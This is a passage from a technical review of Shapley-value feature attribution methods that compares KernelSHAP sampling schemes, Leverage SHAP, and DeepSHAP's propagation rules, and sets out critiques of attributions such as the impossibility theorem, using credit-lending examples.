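Suppose a model adds up 20 features, each of which raises the output by 1, so every Shapley value is 1. With the default setting, at most ten features receive an attribution, and since the total must still be 20, their attributions average at least 2. This violates the symmetry condition, one of the axioms that justify the method. A larger sample doesn't help, because the limit of ten still applies. To get the Shapley values, the user has to raise the limit to 20.

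The limit of ten has been the default since version 0.47.0. Earlier versions selected features by a statistical criterion if the sample covered less than 20 percent of all coalitions, and otherwise kept all features. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 but do not mention the change. Two studies that report "KernelSHAP with default settings" may therefore have run different procedures if one predates that version.

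### The 2017 test

Lundberg and Lee tested how many model evaluations KernelSHAP needs on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They estimated the attribution of one feature for a single input 200 times at each sample size, and compared KernelSHAP with LIME and with Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each feature's average marginal contribution separately. KernelSHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer evaluations than Shapley sampling, while LIME could converge to a value other than the Shapley value.

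KernelSHAP improves on Shapley sampling because every output in the regression helps to estimate all the coefficients. But the comparison covered only two inputs, and KernelSHAP ran with a lasso, which suits a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features. Later work has compared the estimators on many more predictions and improved considerably on the 2017 version of KernelSHAP.

### Paired sampling

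The most effective improvement is also one of the simplest. Whenever the software draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the coalition of all the other features. Covert and Lee proposed this and measured how many evaluations each estimator took to reach the same accuracy on 100 predictions from each of four datasets. They also tested a version of KernelSHAP that is provably unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true value. The numbers are multiples of what the fastest estimator needed:

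| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Unbiased version | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

Pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. The unbiased version did badly because it is more sensitive to chance imbalances in the sample, such as a feature that appears too often. In KernelSHAP, these imbalances affect both sides of the regression and largely cancel. If the model is purely additive, KernelSHAP is exact once the sample is large enough to determine the coefficients, while the unbiased version still varies from run to run. KernelSHAP's bias was negligible in these experiments, but Mayer and Wüthrich point out that it is not strictly unbiased, since a random sample always has some chance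 of leaving the coefficients undetermined.

Pairing helps so much because it cancels the product terms that come from interactions between two features. Since the total is fixed, a paired regression depends only on the difference v(S) − v(N∖S) within each pair. Suppose two features add c to the output when both are present, and let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The interaction contributes c·z₁z₂ to the output for S and c·(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) to the output for the complement. The difference is c·(z₁ + z₂ − 1), which a linear model can fit exactly by giving each feature c/2.

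In the invented three-feature model, adding the complements of the two sampled coalitions changes the estimate from (0, 0, 6) to the exact (3, 3, 0). Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is always exact if no interaction involves more than two features and the sample determines the coefficients.

*PolySHAP* (2026) extends the result to models with larger interactions. It adds interaction terms to the regression, which improves the estimates if there are enough samples to fit the extra terms. With paired sampling, however, plain KernelSHAP already gives the same attributions as a regression with all the two-feature terms. In experiments, adding four-feature terms to a paired regression that already had three-feature terms also made no difference.

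Pairing doesn't always help other estimators. *Adalina* (2026) analyses a family of them and derives the exact condition under which pairing reduces the error. Pairing can make the estimates worse if the product of a coalition's output and its complement's output is not positive on average.

### Leverage SHAP

Pairing still requires a rule for choosing which coalitions to draw. KernelSHAP draws them in proportion to their weight in the regression. No proof supports this choice, though it seems natural. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced this rule with leverage score sampling, a technique from regression theory.

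The *leverage score* of a data point measures how much the fit depends on it, and is high for points unlike the rest. Calculating the scores normally requires listing all 2^M − 2 coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that for this regression, the score of a coalition of size s is one divided by the number of coalitions of that size. Sampling in proportion to the scores therefore gives every size the same total probability, so the algorithm can pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. It adjusts the regression weights to account for the different sampling probabilities.

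With 100 features, about 20 percent of the coalitions KernelSHAP samples have size 1 or 99, compared with 2 percent for Leverage SHAP. Coalitions of size 50 make up 0.4 percent of KernelSHAP's samples and 1 percent of Leverage SHAP's.

Musco and Witter proved that a number of evaluations proportional to M log(M/δ) + M/(εδ) is enough to bring the squared error of the regression within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with probability 1 − δ. The estimated attributions φ̂ then satisfy

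$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

γ measures how far the model is from additive. It equals the squared misfits of the best linear model divided by the squared differences between that model's predictions and those of an equal split among the features. In the two-feature example, both misfits are 0.5 and both differences are 1.5, so γ = 1/9. For an additive model, γ is zero and the estimate is exact. When features interact strongly, γ can be large and the guarantee weak. Musco and Witter found that the actual error also grew with γ for every regression-based estimator they tried.

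They tested the method on eight datasets, using tree models, for which a faster algorithm could compute exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean squared error at ten evaluations per feature, as a percentage of the squared size of the attributions. It omits the Iris dataset, which has so few features that ten evaluations per feature are enough to cover every coalition.

| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
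|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 5.9 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Correlated | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| NHANES | 5.4 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Communities | 11.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Leverage SHAP reduced the library's error by 29 to 92 percent. The errors are squared, so the 1.4 percent error for Communities still means the attributions were off by roughly 12 percent of their size. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing and from not drawing the same coalition twice, two techniques the library already uses. Pairing alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

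All the test models were collections of trees with a depth of at most four, so no single tree could combine more than four features. Pairing works best on interactions among few features, and the gains may be smaller for a deep network. The tested code also fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, whereas the proof assumes this number is random. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold anyway but haven't proved it.

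### Work since 2025

When Leverage SHAP appeared, nobody had proved a comparable guarantee for KernelSHAP at a limited sample size. Tyler Chen and colleagues proved one in 2025. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the number of evaluations needed before the error is mainly the part that shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. On the order of M log⁴M evaluations suffice for KernelSHAP, and M log²M for Leverage SHAP. Both are upper bounds with unknown constants, so users can't infer from their ratio how much time Leverage SHAP would save. But both grow faster than the number of features, while the library's default adds only two evaluations for each new feature.

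The best way to distribute the draws across coalition sizes is unsettled. For the estimators that *Adalina* analyses, the optimal probability of drawing a coalition of size s is proportional to 1/√(s(M − s)). This lies between KernelSHAP's probabilities, which are proportional to 1/(s(M − s)), and Leverage SHAP's, which are equal for all sizes.

Liu and colleagues replace the regression with a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. To compute a feature's Shapley value, the formula includes every other feature in the coalition independently with probability t, then averages the feature's expected marginal contribution over all t from 0 to 1. In the two-feature example, x1 adds 3 if x2 is absent and 2 if it is present, so its expected contribution is 3 − t, which averages 2.5. Their algorithm evaluates 11 or 21 values of t and spreads its draws over coalition sizes with weights closely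 related to leverage scores. They report results competitive with existing methods on three datasets, one with 121 features. However, they divide up a model's overall predictive performance instead of a single prediction, so the results don't show how well the algorithm would explain one applicant's refusal.

A stronger alternative is *PermutationSHAP*, which adds features one at a time in a random order and records what each contributes. The paired version also repeats this in reverse order. For 30 features, one such pair of orders takes 60 evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single pair gives the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features.

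They prefer PermutationSHAP to KernelSHAP because a feature that doesn't interact with others contributes the same amount in every order. A single order is therefore enough to get its attribution right, and a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. In KernelSHAP's regression, sampling error from interactions among the other features can affect that feature's attribution, even with pairing. However, Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP had consistently lower overall error than PermutationSHAP. On this evidence, a lender who wants the most accurate attributions overall would choose Leverage SHAP. An examiner checking whether a model ignores an applicant's age would do better with PermutationSHAP, since any nonzero attribution would mean that the model uses age.

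## DeepSHAP: passing contributions back through the network

DeepSHAP needs far less computation than KernelSHAP because it uses the structure of a neural network. Each unit in the network performs a simple operation, so a simple rule can divide the change in the unit's output among its inputs. DeepSHAP applies such rules layer by layer, from the output back to the features. With one baseline, this takes a single backward pass, about as much computation as one gradient. The resulting contributions approximate the Shapley values.

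### DeepLIFT's multipliers

The rules come from DeepLIFT. The software runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records the value of every unit both times. Δ stands for the value at the input minus the value at the baseline. If C is the part of the change in a later unit t that the method credits to an earlier unit x, the *multiplier* from x to t is

$$m_{x\to t} = \frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x}$$

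A multiplier resembles a slope, but it covers the whole change from baseline to input instead of a tiny one. Shrikumar and colleagues derive the multipliers from two basic rules:

- **Linear rule:** in a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its own change, so the multiplier is the weight. The constant term is the same in both runs and gets no credit.
- **Rescale rule:** in a function y of a single input x, such as a ReLU, the whole change comes from that input, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx. If Δx is close to zero, the ordinary slope replaces the ratio, because dividing by a tiny number is numerically unstable.

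A chain rule connects the layers. If feature xᵢ affects the output z through several units yⱼ, then

$$m_{x_i\to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\, m_{y_j\to z}$$

The software multiplies the multipliers along each route and adds up the products, just as it does with slopes when it computes a gradient. The attribution of xᵢ is its multiplier to the output times Δxᵢ. Since each rule divides up exactly the change it starts with, the attributions satisfy completeness.

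Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The gradient at the input is zero, and resetting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. With the Rescale rule, the value inside the ReLU falls by 2 (from 1 to −1) while the ReLU's output falls by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. Multiplying along each feature's path through the network gives (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Each feature changes by 1, so each gets half the credit.

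The ratio also avoids sudden jumps in the contributions. For ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0, multiplying the feature by its gradient gives 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1. The Rescale rule gives 0 and 0.1 at the same two points.

### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule combines all of a unit's inputs into one total, which can hide a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel. For example, the smaller of two numbers x1 and x2 equals x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 1. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 1. Feature x1 then gets 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and x2 gets all the credit. Yet returning either feature to its baseline would make the output 0, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

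Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the positive contributions to a unit from the negative ones. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, the rule credits the positive part with the average of its effects on the unit's output before and after the negative part is added. In the example, the positive part is +3 and the negative part is −1. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, so it gets 2.5. The negative part gets the average of −1 and 0, which is −0.5. Feature x1 therefore gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and x2 gets 0.5, which matches the Shapley values.

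RevealCancel is a Shapley calculation with two players, the positive part and the negative part. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) makes this connection explicit. It treats each player as a group of inputs, with one group per unit under the Rescale rule and two under RevealCancel. Both rules then divide each group's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. More groups would approximate the Shapley values more closely, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

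RevealCancel therefore doesn't help when the interacting features push in the same direction. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both contributions are positive, so both rules give 4/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2.

Chen and colleagues tested the rules on a single ReLU of four features, using 100 random inputs. A variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than the Rescale rule did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. But this result may not hold for deep networks. Chen and colleagues used the Rescale rule in most of their other experiments and called for more tests of RevealCancel.

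### From the mean input to a background set

The name DeepSHAP refers to two versions of the method. In the 2017 version, Lundberg and Lee used the mean input as the only baseline. They also replaced DeepLIFT's rules with the exact Shapley values of a network's components wherever these were easy to compute. For a function of one input, this gives the same result as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. It changed the contributions for *max pooling* units, which output the largest of their inputs.

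In a study meant to show that the new division was sensible, 52 participants divided $5 among three men who had together earned $1 for each point of their highest score. The men scored 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, but only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar. The participants' answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other methods. This supports the claim that the division is fair, but it doesn't show that DeepSHAP describes a deep network accurately.

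Using the mean input as the baseline is correct for a linear model, where the prediction for the mean input equals the mean prediction. In a non-linear model, the two generally differ. Chen and colleagues corrected this in 2019 by using each input in a background set as a baseline and averaging the resulting attributions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee developed this version further in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021).

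Averaging is right because the Shapley value is linear. Under interventional replacement, the value of a coalition is an average over the background set B:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} v_b(S)$$

Here v_b(S) is the value of S with b as the only baseline. By linearity, the Shapley values of this average are the averages of the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi_i(v_b)$$

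DeepSHAP replaces each φᵢ(v_b) with DeepLIFT's attribution. The averaging adds no error, so any difference from the Shapley values for that background set comes from the backward pass.

The two-feature example, F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1), shows both effects. Take the background set used earlier for KernelSHAP, which contains (0, 0) and (2, 0):

- With baseline (0, 0), the value inside the outer ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2. The multiplier is 2/3, and the attributions are 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 and −1 × 2/3 = −2/3.
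- With baseline (2, 0), the value inside the outer ReLU rises from 1 to 2, as does the output. The multiplier is 1, and the attributions are 2 and −1.

The average of the two is 2.33 for x1 and −0.83 for x2. If the mean input (1, 0) is the only baseline, the multiplier is again 1, but the attributions are 3 and −1.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, background set | 2.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
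| DeepSHAP, background set | 2.33 | −0.83 | 1.5 |
| DeepSHAP, mean input as baseline | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The average prediction over the background set is 0.5, but the prediction for the mean input is 0. The 2017 version therefore divides up the wrong total. The later version has the right total and is off by only 0.08 for each feature.

A background set also helps with features that match a single baseline. Against that baseline alone, such a feature has Δx = 0 and gets no credit, whatever its role. In 2021, Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions for pictures of dark objects, including a plane, a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels received very little credit with an all-black baseline, but a large share with 1,000 random training images as the background set.

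### The same function, different attributions

The network ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) computes the same function as the two-feature example. Both return 0 when x1 is at most 1, and ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2)) when x1 is greater than 1.

In this second network, with input (4, 1) and baseline (0, 0), x1 − 1 rises by 4, from −1 to 3, while its ReLU rises by 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. The value inside the outer ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 2, so the outer multiplier is 1. The attributions are 4 × 3/4 = 3 for x1 and −1 for x2.

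| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 8/3, −2/3 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3, −2/3 | 8/3, −2/3 |
| Shapley values | 5/2, −1/2 | 5/2, −1/2 |

This violates implementation invariance. It happens because DeepLIFT compares only the network's values at the baseline and at the input. In the second network, the value inside the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −1/4 along the straight line from baseline to input, and then rises to 2, so the output stays at 0 during the dip. Integrated gradients accounts for the dip, but the Rescale rule uses only the overall change from 0 to 2, so it treats the outer ReLU as active throughout. In the first network, the inner ReLUs never switch on or off between the baseline and the input, so the Rescale multiplier equals the average slope and the two methods agree.

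Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that the chain rule holds for slopes but not, in general, for finite differences. The inequality they print to show this involves only a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate differences cancel and both sides are equal. The rule breaks down when several features combine in one unit, as they do here. They also argue that invariance matters because training can arrive at different parameters for the same function depending on where it starts, and an explanation should not depend on the starting point.

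RevealCancel gives 5/2 and −1/2 for both networks, because x1 makes the only positive contribution to the outer ReLU and x2 makes the only negative one. But Sundararajan and Najmi use the product x1·x2·x3 to show that a better rule for each unit doesn't solve the problem in general. All three features are 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so each Shapley value is 1/3 by symmetry.

Suppose a network multiplies x1 by x2, then multiplies the result by x3. At the last step, x3 and the product x1·x2 each get 1/2, and x1 and x2 share the product's half equally. The attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each step uses exact Shapley values, but the combined result is wrong, and changing the order of multiplication changes the most important feature from x3 to x1. Averaging over a background set doesn't fix this, because the grouping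 distorts the attributions for each baseline before they are averaged.

For a lender, this means that two models that make identical decisions could lead to different main reasons for refusing the same applicant. These constructed examples don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Chains of separate models

DeepSHAP's ability to work backwards in stages is also useful for explaining a chain of separate models. For example, a lender's model may use a credit score and a fraud score from other companies' models. KernelSHAP could explain the whole chain only if someone could run all the models together, which the companies may refuse to allow because their models are proprietary.

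Chen and colleagues' 2021 version doesn't require companies to share their models. The lender computes how much each score contributed to its decision and sends that number to the company that produced the score. The company divides it among its own features in proportion to their contributions to the score, and sends the result back. All the companies must use the same set of baselines, but each can choose a method that suits its model, provided the attributions satisfy completeness. In a simulated example, the method traced the influence of the two scores back to items such as the age of the oldest account and the time since the last late payment.

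The procedure is exact if all the models are linear, but it can be very inaccurate for models whose output changes in steps. In an invented example, the baseline applicant has a credit score of 600 and another applicant has 601. A long credit history raised the second applicant's score by 41 points, and a late payment lowered it by 40. The lender's model adds 0.5 to its output for any score above 600, so the one-point difference contributes 0.5, or 0.5 per point. Passing this rate back gives 20.5 to the credit history and −20 to the late payment, although the credit score can never change the lender's output by more than 0.5. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the credit history and 0 for the late payment.

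Completeness holds in this example, so checking the sum of the contributions would not reveal the problem. A single ReLU cannot inflate contributions this way, because its output never changes by more than its input and its multiplier is always between 0 and 1.

If the applicant's score equals the baseline score, the formula would divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues set the result to zero. The features behind the score then get no credit, even if they had large effects that cancelled out.

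### What its developers recommend

The main objection to DeepSHAP is that it does not guarantee properties such as implementation invariance, and Chen and colleagues accept this as an inherent limitation. They suggest using it to debug models or to find scientific leads to study further, especially when the model or the number of features is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they consider it more appropriate to run a method with such guarantees to completion, or to use a model that people can interpret directly.

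However, their own credit example is a high-stakes decision. They answer that exact methods and interpretable models are not feasible when several companies own parts of the system. That is a reason to prefer DeepSHAP to no explanation, but it doesn't make the attributions more accurate.

In DeepSHAP's favour, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that many methods which pass modified signals backwards ignore the parameters of a network's later layers, but that DeepLIFT is an exception. Its attributions depend on the whole network, although they also depend on how the layers are arranged.

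One of their experiments shows the recommended use in debugging. They trained a model to predict mortality from health surveys, then converted people's weight from kilograms to pounds in two later rounds of the survey. Attributions of the model's predictions had roughly the same shape as before, so the error was hard to spot. They then applied DeepSHAP to the *loss*, which measures how wrong each prediction is. The attributions for weight clearly revealed the fault among people who had died, but not among survivors, because the model associated higher weight with lower mortality and the inflated numbers made its correct predictions more confident. A developer who missed the fault in one group could still find it in the other, but an applicant given a wrong explanation has no other explanation to compare it with.

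### Software and the completeness check

DeepSHAP needs a rule for every type of layer. The Linear and Rescale rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, and the 2017 version added a rule for max pooling. None of these rules covers a layer that multiplies two computed values. Recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, multiply values this way in their gates, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do so in their attention layers. Software can add a rule for products, but the attributions may then depend on the order of multiplication, as the example x1·x2·x3 shows.

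Kundaje Lab tested its original *DeepLIFT* code with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, which date from 2018 and 2019. The lab refers users with newer software or other architectures to other implementations. The SHAP library implements DeepSHAP as DeepExplainer, and Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch networks, implements it as DeepLiftShap. Because the result depends on the rule for each layer, a study should name the library and its version as well as the method.

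Checking completeness can reveal a layer that the software handles incorrectly. Suppose a program has no rule for the outer ReLU in the first network and uses its ordinary slope of 1 instead of the multiplier 2/3. The attributions become 4 and −1, which sum to 3 instead of 2. DeepSHAP doesn't approximate an integral in steps as integrated gradients does, so a gap larger than rounding error means a rule is missing or wrong.

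Attributions can have the correct sum and still differ from the Shapley values, as (8/3, −2/3) and (3, −1) both do. Repeating the run won't reveal the error, because DeepSHAP always gives the same answer for the same network, input and background set. Chen and colleagues describe DeepSHAP in their survey as a biased estimator, meaning that its error is systematic. A larger background set makes DeepSHAP's average more representative but doesn't remove the error from the backward passes, whereas more computation brings KernelSHAP's attributions closer to the Shapley values.

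### Running cost

We can compare the computation each method needs on two cases, a table with 20 features and a window of sensor data with 9 channels and 128 time steps (1,152 features). For M features, KernelSHAP uses 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default, which is 2,088 for the table and 4,352 for the window. Each coalition requires one model evaluation per background sample. The figures for integrated gradients use the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, although some networks need more.

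| Case | KernelSHAP: model evaluations | Integrated gradients: gradient computations | DeepSHAP: backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 features, one baseline | 2,088 | 20–300 | 1 |
| 20 features, 100 background samples | 208,800 | 2,000–30,000 | 100 |
| Sensor window, one baseline | 4,352 | 20–300 | 1 |
| Sensor window, 100 background samples | 435,200 | 2,000–30,000 | 100 |

A gradient computation or a DeepSHAP pass runs the network forwards as well as backwards, so it might take about three times as long as a plain evaluation. On that assumption, DeepSHAP with 100 background samples takes as long as 300 evaluations. KernelSHAP would take about 700 times as long as DeepSHAP for the table and about 1,450 times as long for the sensor window. Chen and colleagues also measured large reductions in computation in 2021, though for chains of mixed models.

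DeepSHAP with 100 background samples takes about as much compute as integrated gradients with one baseline and 100 steps. If both use the same baselines, DeepSHAP takes less compute by a factor equal to the number of steps.

KernelSHAP needs more evaluations for the sensor window than the table shows, because the default allows fewer than four coalitions per feature. Musco and Witter's accuracy tests used ten coalitions per feature, and at that rate one explanation would take 1,152,000 evaluations. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients need no more passes for 1,152 features than for 20, although each pass takes longer in a larger network.

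Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), a 2019 method, is one option between these extremes. It passes probability distributions forwards through the network to represent random coalitions of each size. According to the survey, its estimates are less biased than DeepLIFT's. But the number of model evaluations it needs ranges from the number of features to about the square of that number, which is 20 to roughly 400 for the table and 1,152 to roughly 1.3 million for the sensor window.

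If the user only wants to know which sensor channels mattered, KernelSHAP can treat each channel as a single feature. Nine channels form 510 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so 100 background samples require about 51,000 evaluations, about an eighth as many as the default run on individual readings. This gives the channels' exact Shapley values for that background set, but it doesn't show when in the window each channel mattered.

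## The objection that none of the three answers the user's question

An applicant who is refused credit often wants to know what to do next, such as whether using less of their credit limit would help. The answer depends on how the model behaves near the applicant's record. Critics argue that attributions can be useless for such questions, because the methods compare the record with a reference that may be far from it.

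### Two models with the same attribution

Take two models with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 2.5x − 1.5x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this change, so with only one feature, all three methods return an attribution of 1 for both models. But g peaks at x = 5/6 and is falling at x = 1.

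| Question | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the output 1 and not the baseline's 0? (attribution) | 1 | 1 |
| How steep is the model at the input? (slope) | 1 | −0.5 |
| What happens if x rises to 1.1? | +0.1 | −0.065 |

Models can also behave identically near the input but get different attributions. Suppose a third model equals x whenever x is above 0.8, but rises to 5 as x falls from 0.8 to 0. It matches f near the input, but its attribution is 1 − 5 = −4.

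*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) had already described a person misled in this way. Its example model is 2 − (x − 1)², whose average prediction is 0 when x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 scores 2 and gets an attribution of +2. This might encourage them to raise x further, which would lower their score because 2 is the model's maximum.

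### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned such examples into a general result. Their user sees a feature's attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". The theorem assumes the following:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
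- The feature can vary around the input, and at least part of the background set lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this if the behaviour is itself made of linear pieces.

Any rule for turning attributions into answers has a lowest probability of being right over all the rising models in the class, and another over all the falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two probabilities can't sum to more than 1, which a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 for each.

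The proof uses a model that depends on feature j alone. By linearity and completeness, the attribution must then be

$$\phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,[f(X)]$$

where μ is the baseline or background set. The behaviour near the input fixes f(x), but the model can still take any values further away, and changing those values changes the average. One can therefore build a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. If the user's rule answers "falling" with probability h when it receives that attribution, it is right with probability h for the falling model and 1 − h for the rising one.

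Bilodeau and colleagues name integrated gradients and SHAP as methods the theorem covers. DeepSHAP is not strictly linear in their sense, because it violates implementation invariance, but the argument still applies to it. In a network connected to only one feature, completeness alone forces the same attribution.

The ordinary gradient does answer the question if the neighbourhood is small enough, although how small depends on the model. In the earlier comparison, the gradient missed an effect that integrated gradients found. Here, integrated gradients misses the slope at the input because it averages the gradient over the whole path.

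The theorem is about the worst models in a large class, and a user who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is linear, the attributions give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at an average case. They used models of the form axⁿ − x, drew a from a standard normal distribution and set the input to 1. They report that the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 percent of these models if xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the background set. That range is correct if x also averages zero over the set, but not in general. If n = 2 and every background value is 0.9, the sign is wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

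### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets, using 20 test inputs per network. For each feature, they made 20 copies of the input, changed that feature by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. They used these outputs to determine the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

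SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On some tabular tasks, the gradient and LIME did much better than guessing, as did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results. For images, the software estimated SHAP values by hiding blocks of pixels, but the questions were about single pixels. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps throughout, which may have been too few for the image networks. DeepSHAP was not tested. The experiments also assess the attributions only on questions about small changes, so they can't show whether the attributions correctly explain the difference from the baseline.

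### Objections to the Shapley value

Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly that the Shapley value suits games better than models. They see no neutral way to treat an absent feature, because one option creates unrealistic combinations of features and the other can credit features the model never uses.

Their next objection concerns models that multiply features. Suppose a model outputs x₁ · x₂, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. At the input (2, 3) the output is 6, and it averages 0 if either feature is absent, so each feature gets 3. At (600, 0.01) the output is again 6 and each feature again gets 3, although one is 60,000 times as large as the other. Kumar and colleagues find this uninformative. But setting either feature to its average would reduce the output to 0, so an equal split reasonably explains why the output is 6 and not 0.

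Duplicated features are a harder case to defend. Suppose the same data also contain x₃, an exact copy of x₂, and the software fills in absent features from their distribution given the features kept (*conditional replacement*). Knowing x₂ then gives the same information as knowing x₃. The Shapley values become 4 for x₁ and 1 each for x₂ and x₃, even though the predictions haven't changed. If x₂ were a protected characteristic and x₃ a perfect proxy for it, the characteristic's share would fall from 3 to 1 merely because the auditor had counted the proxy as a separate feature.

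*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a related problem. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and able to order every pair of features at once. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models, but the result no longer ranks the correlated features against one another. The problem matters more to a biologist looking for genes than to a lender who has to explain one particular model.

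Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the numbers match how people explain things. People tend to prefer necessary causes. If a beetle grows long wings only at a certain temperature and with at least one of two mutations, they will name the temperature. Kumar and colleagues think this conflicts with splitting the credit. Yet when the beetle is at that temperature and has both mutations, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, so it also ranks the temperature first.

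They cite more troubling evidence about actual users. In a 2020 survey, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A 2019 experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. They also warn that a model's builder can manipulate the explanations.

### A logical test of relevance

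Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare attributions with a definition of feature relevance from logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is an *abductive explanation* if no feature can be removed from it without losing the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

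Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that can each be 0 or 1:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. To compute Shapley values, Létoffé and colleagues average over all values of the absent features. The average output is 0.75 with no features fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed, 1.25 with only x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Feature x1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0 even though it is the only relevant feature. Feature x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets all the credit, with a Shapley value of 0.25.

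They show that the same thing can happen in continuous models, and it can also happen with integrated gradients. The smooth function x1 + (1 − x1)(2·x2 − 0.5) gives the four outputs in the table, and with baseline (0, 0) integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to x1 and 1 to x2.

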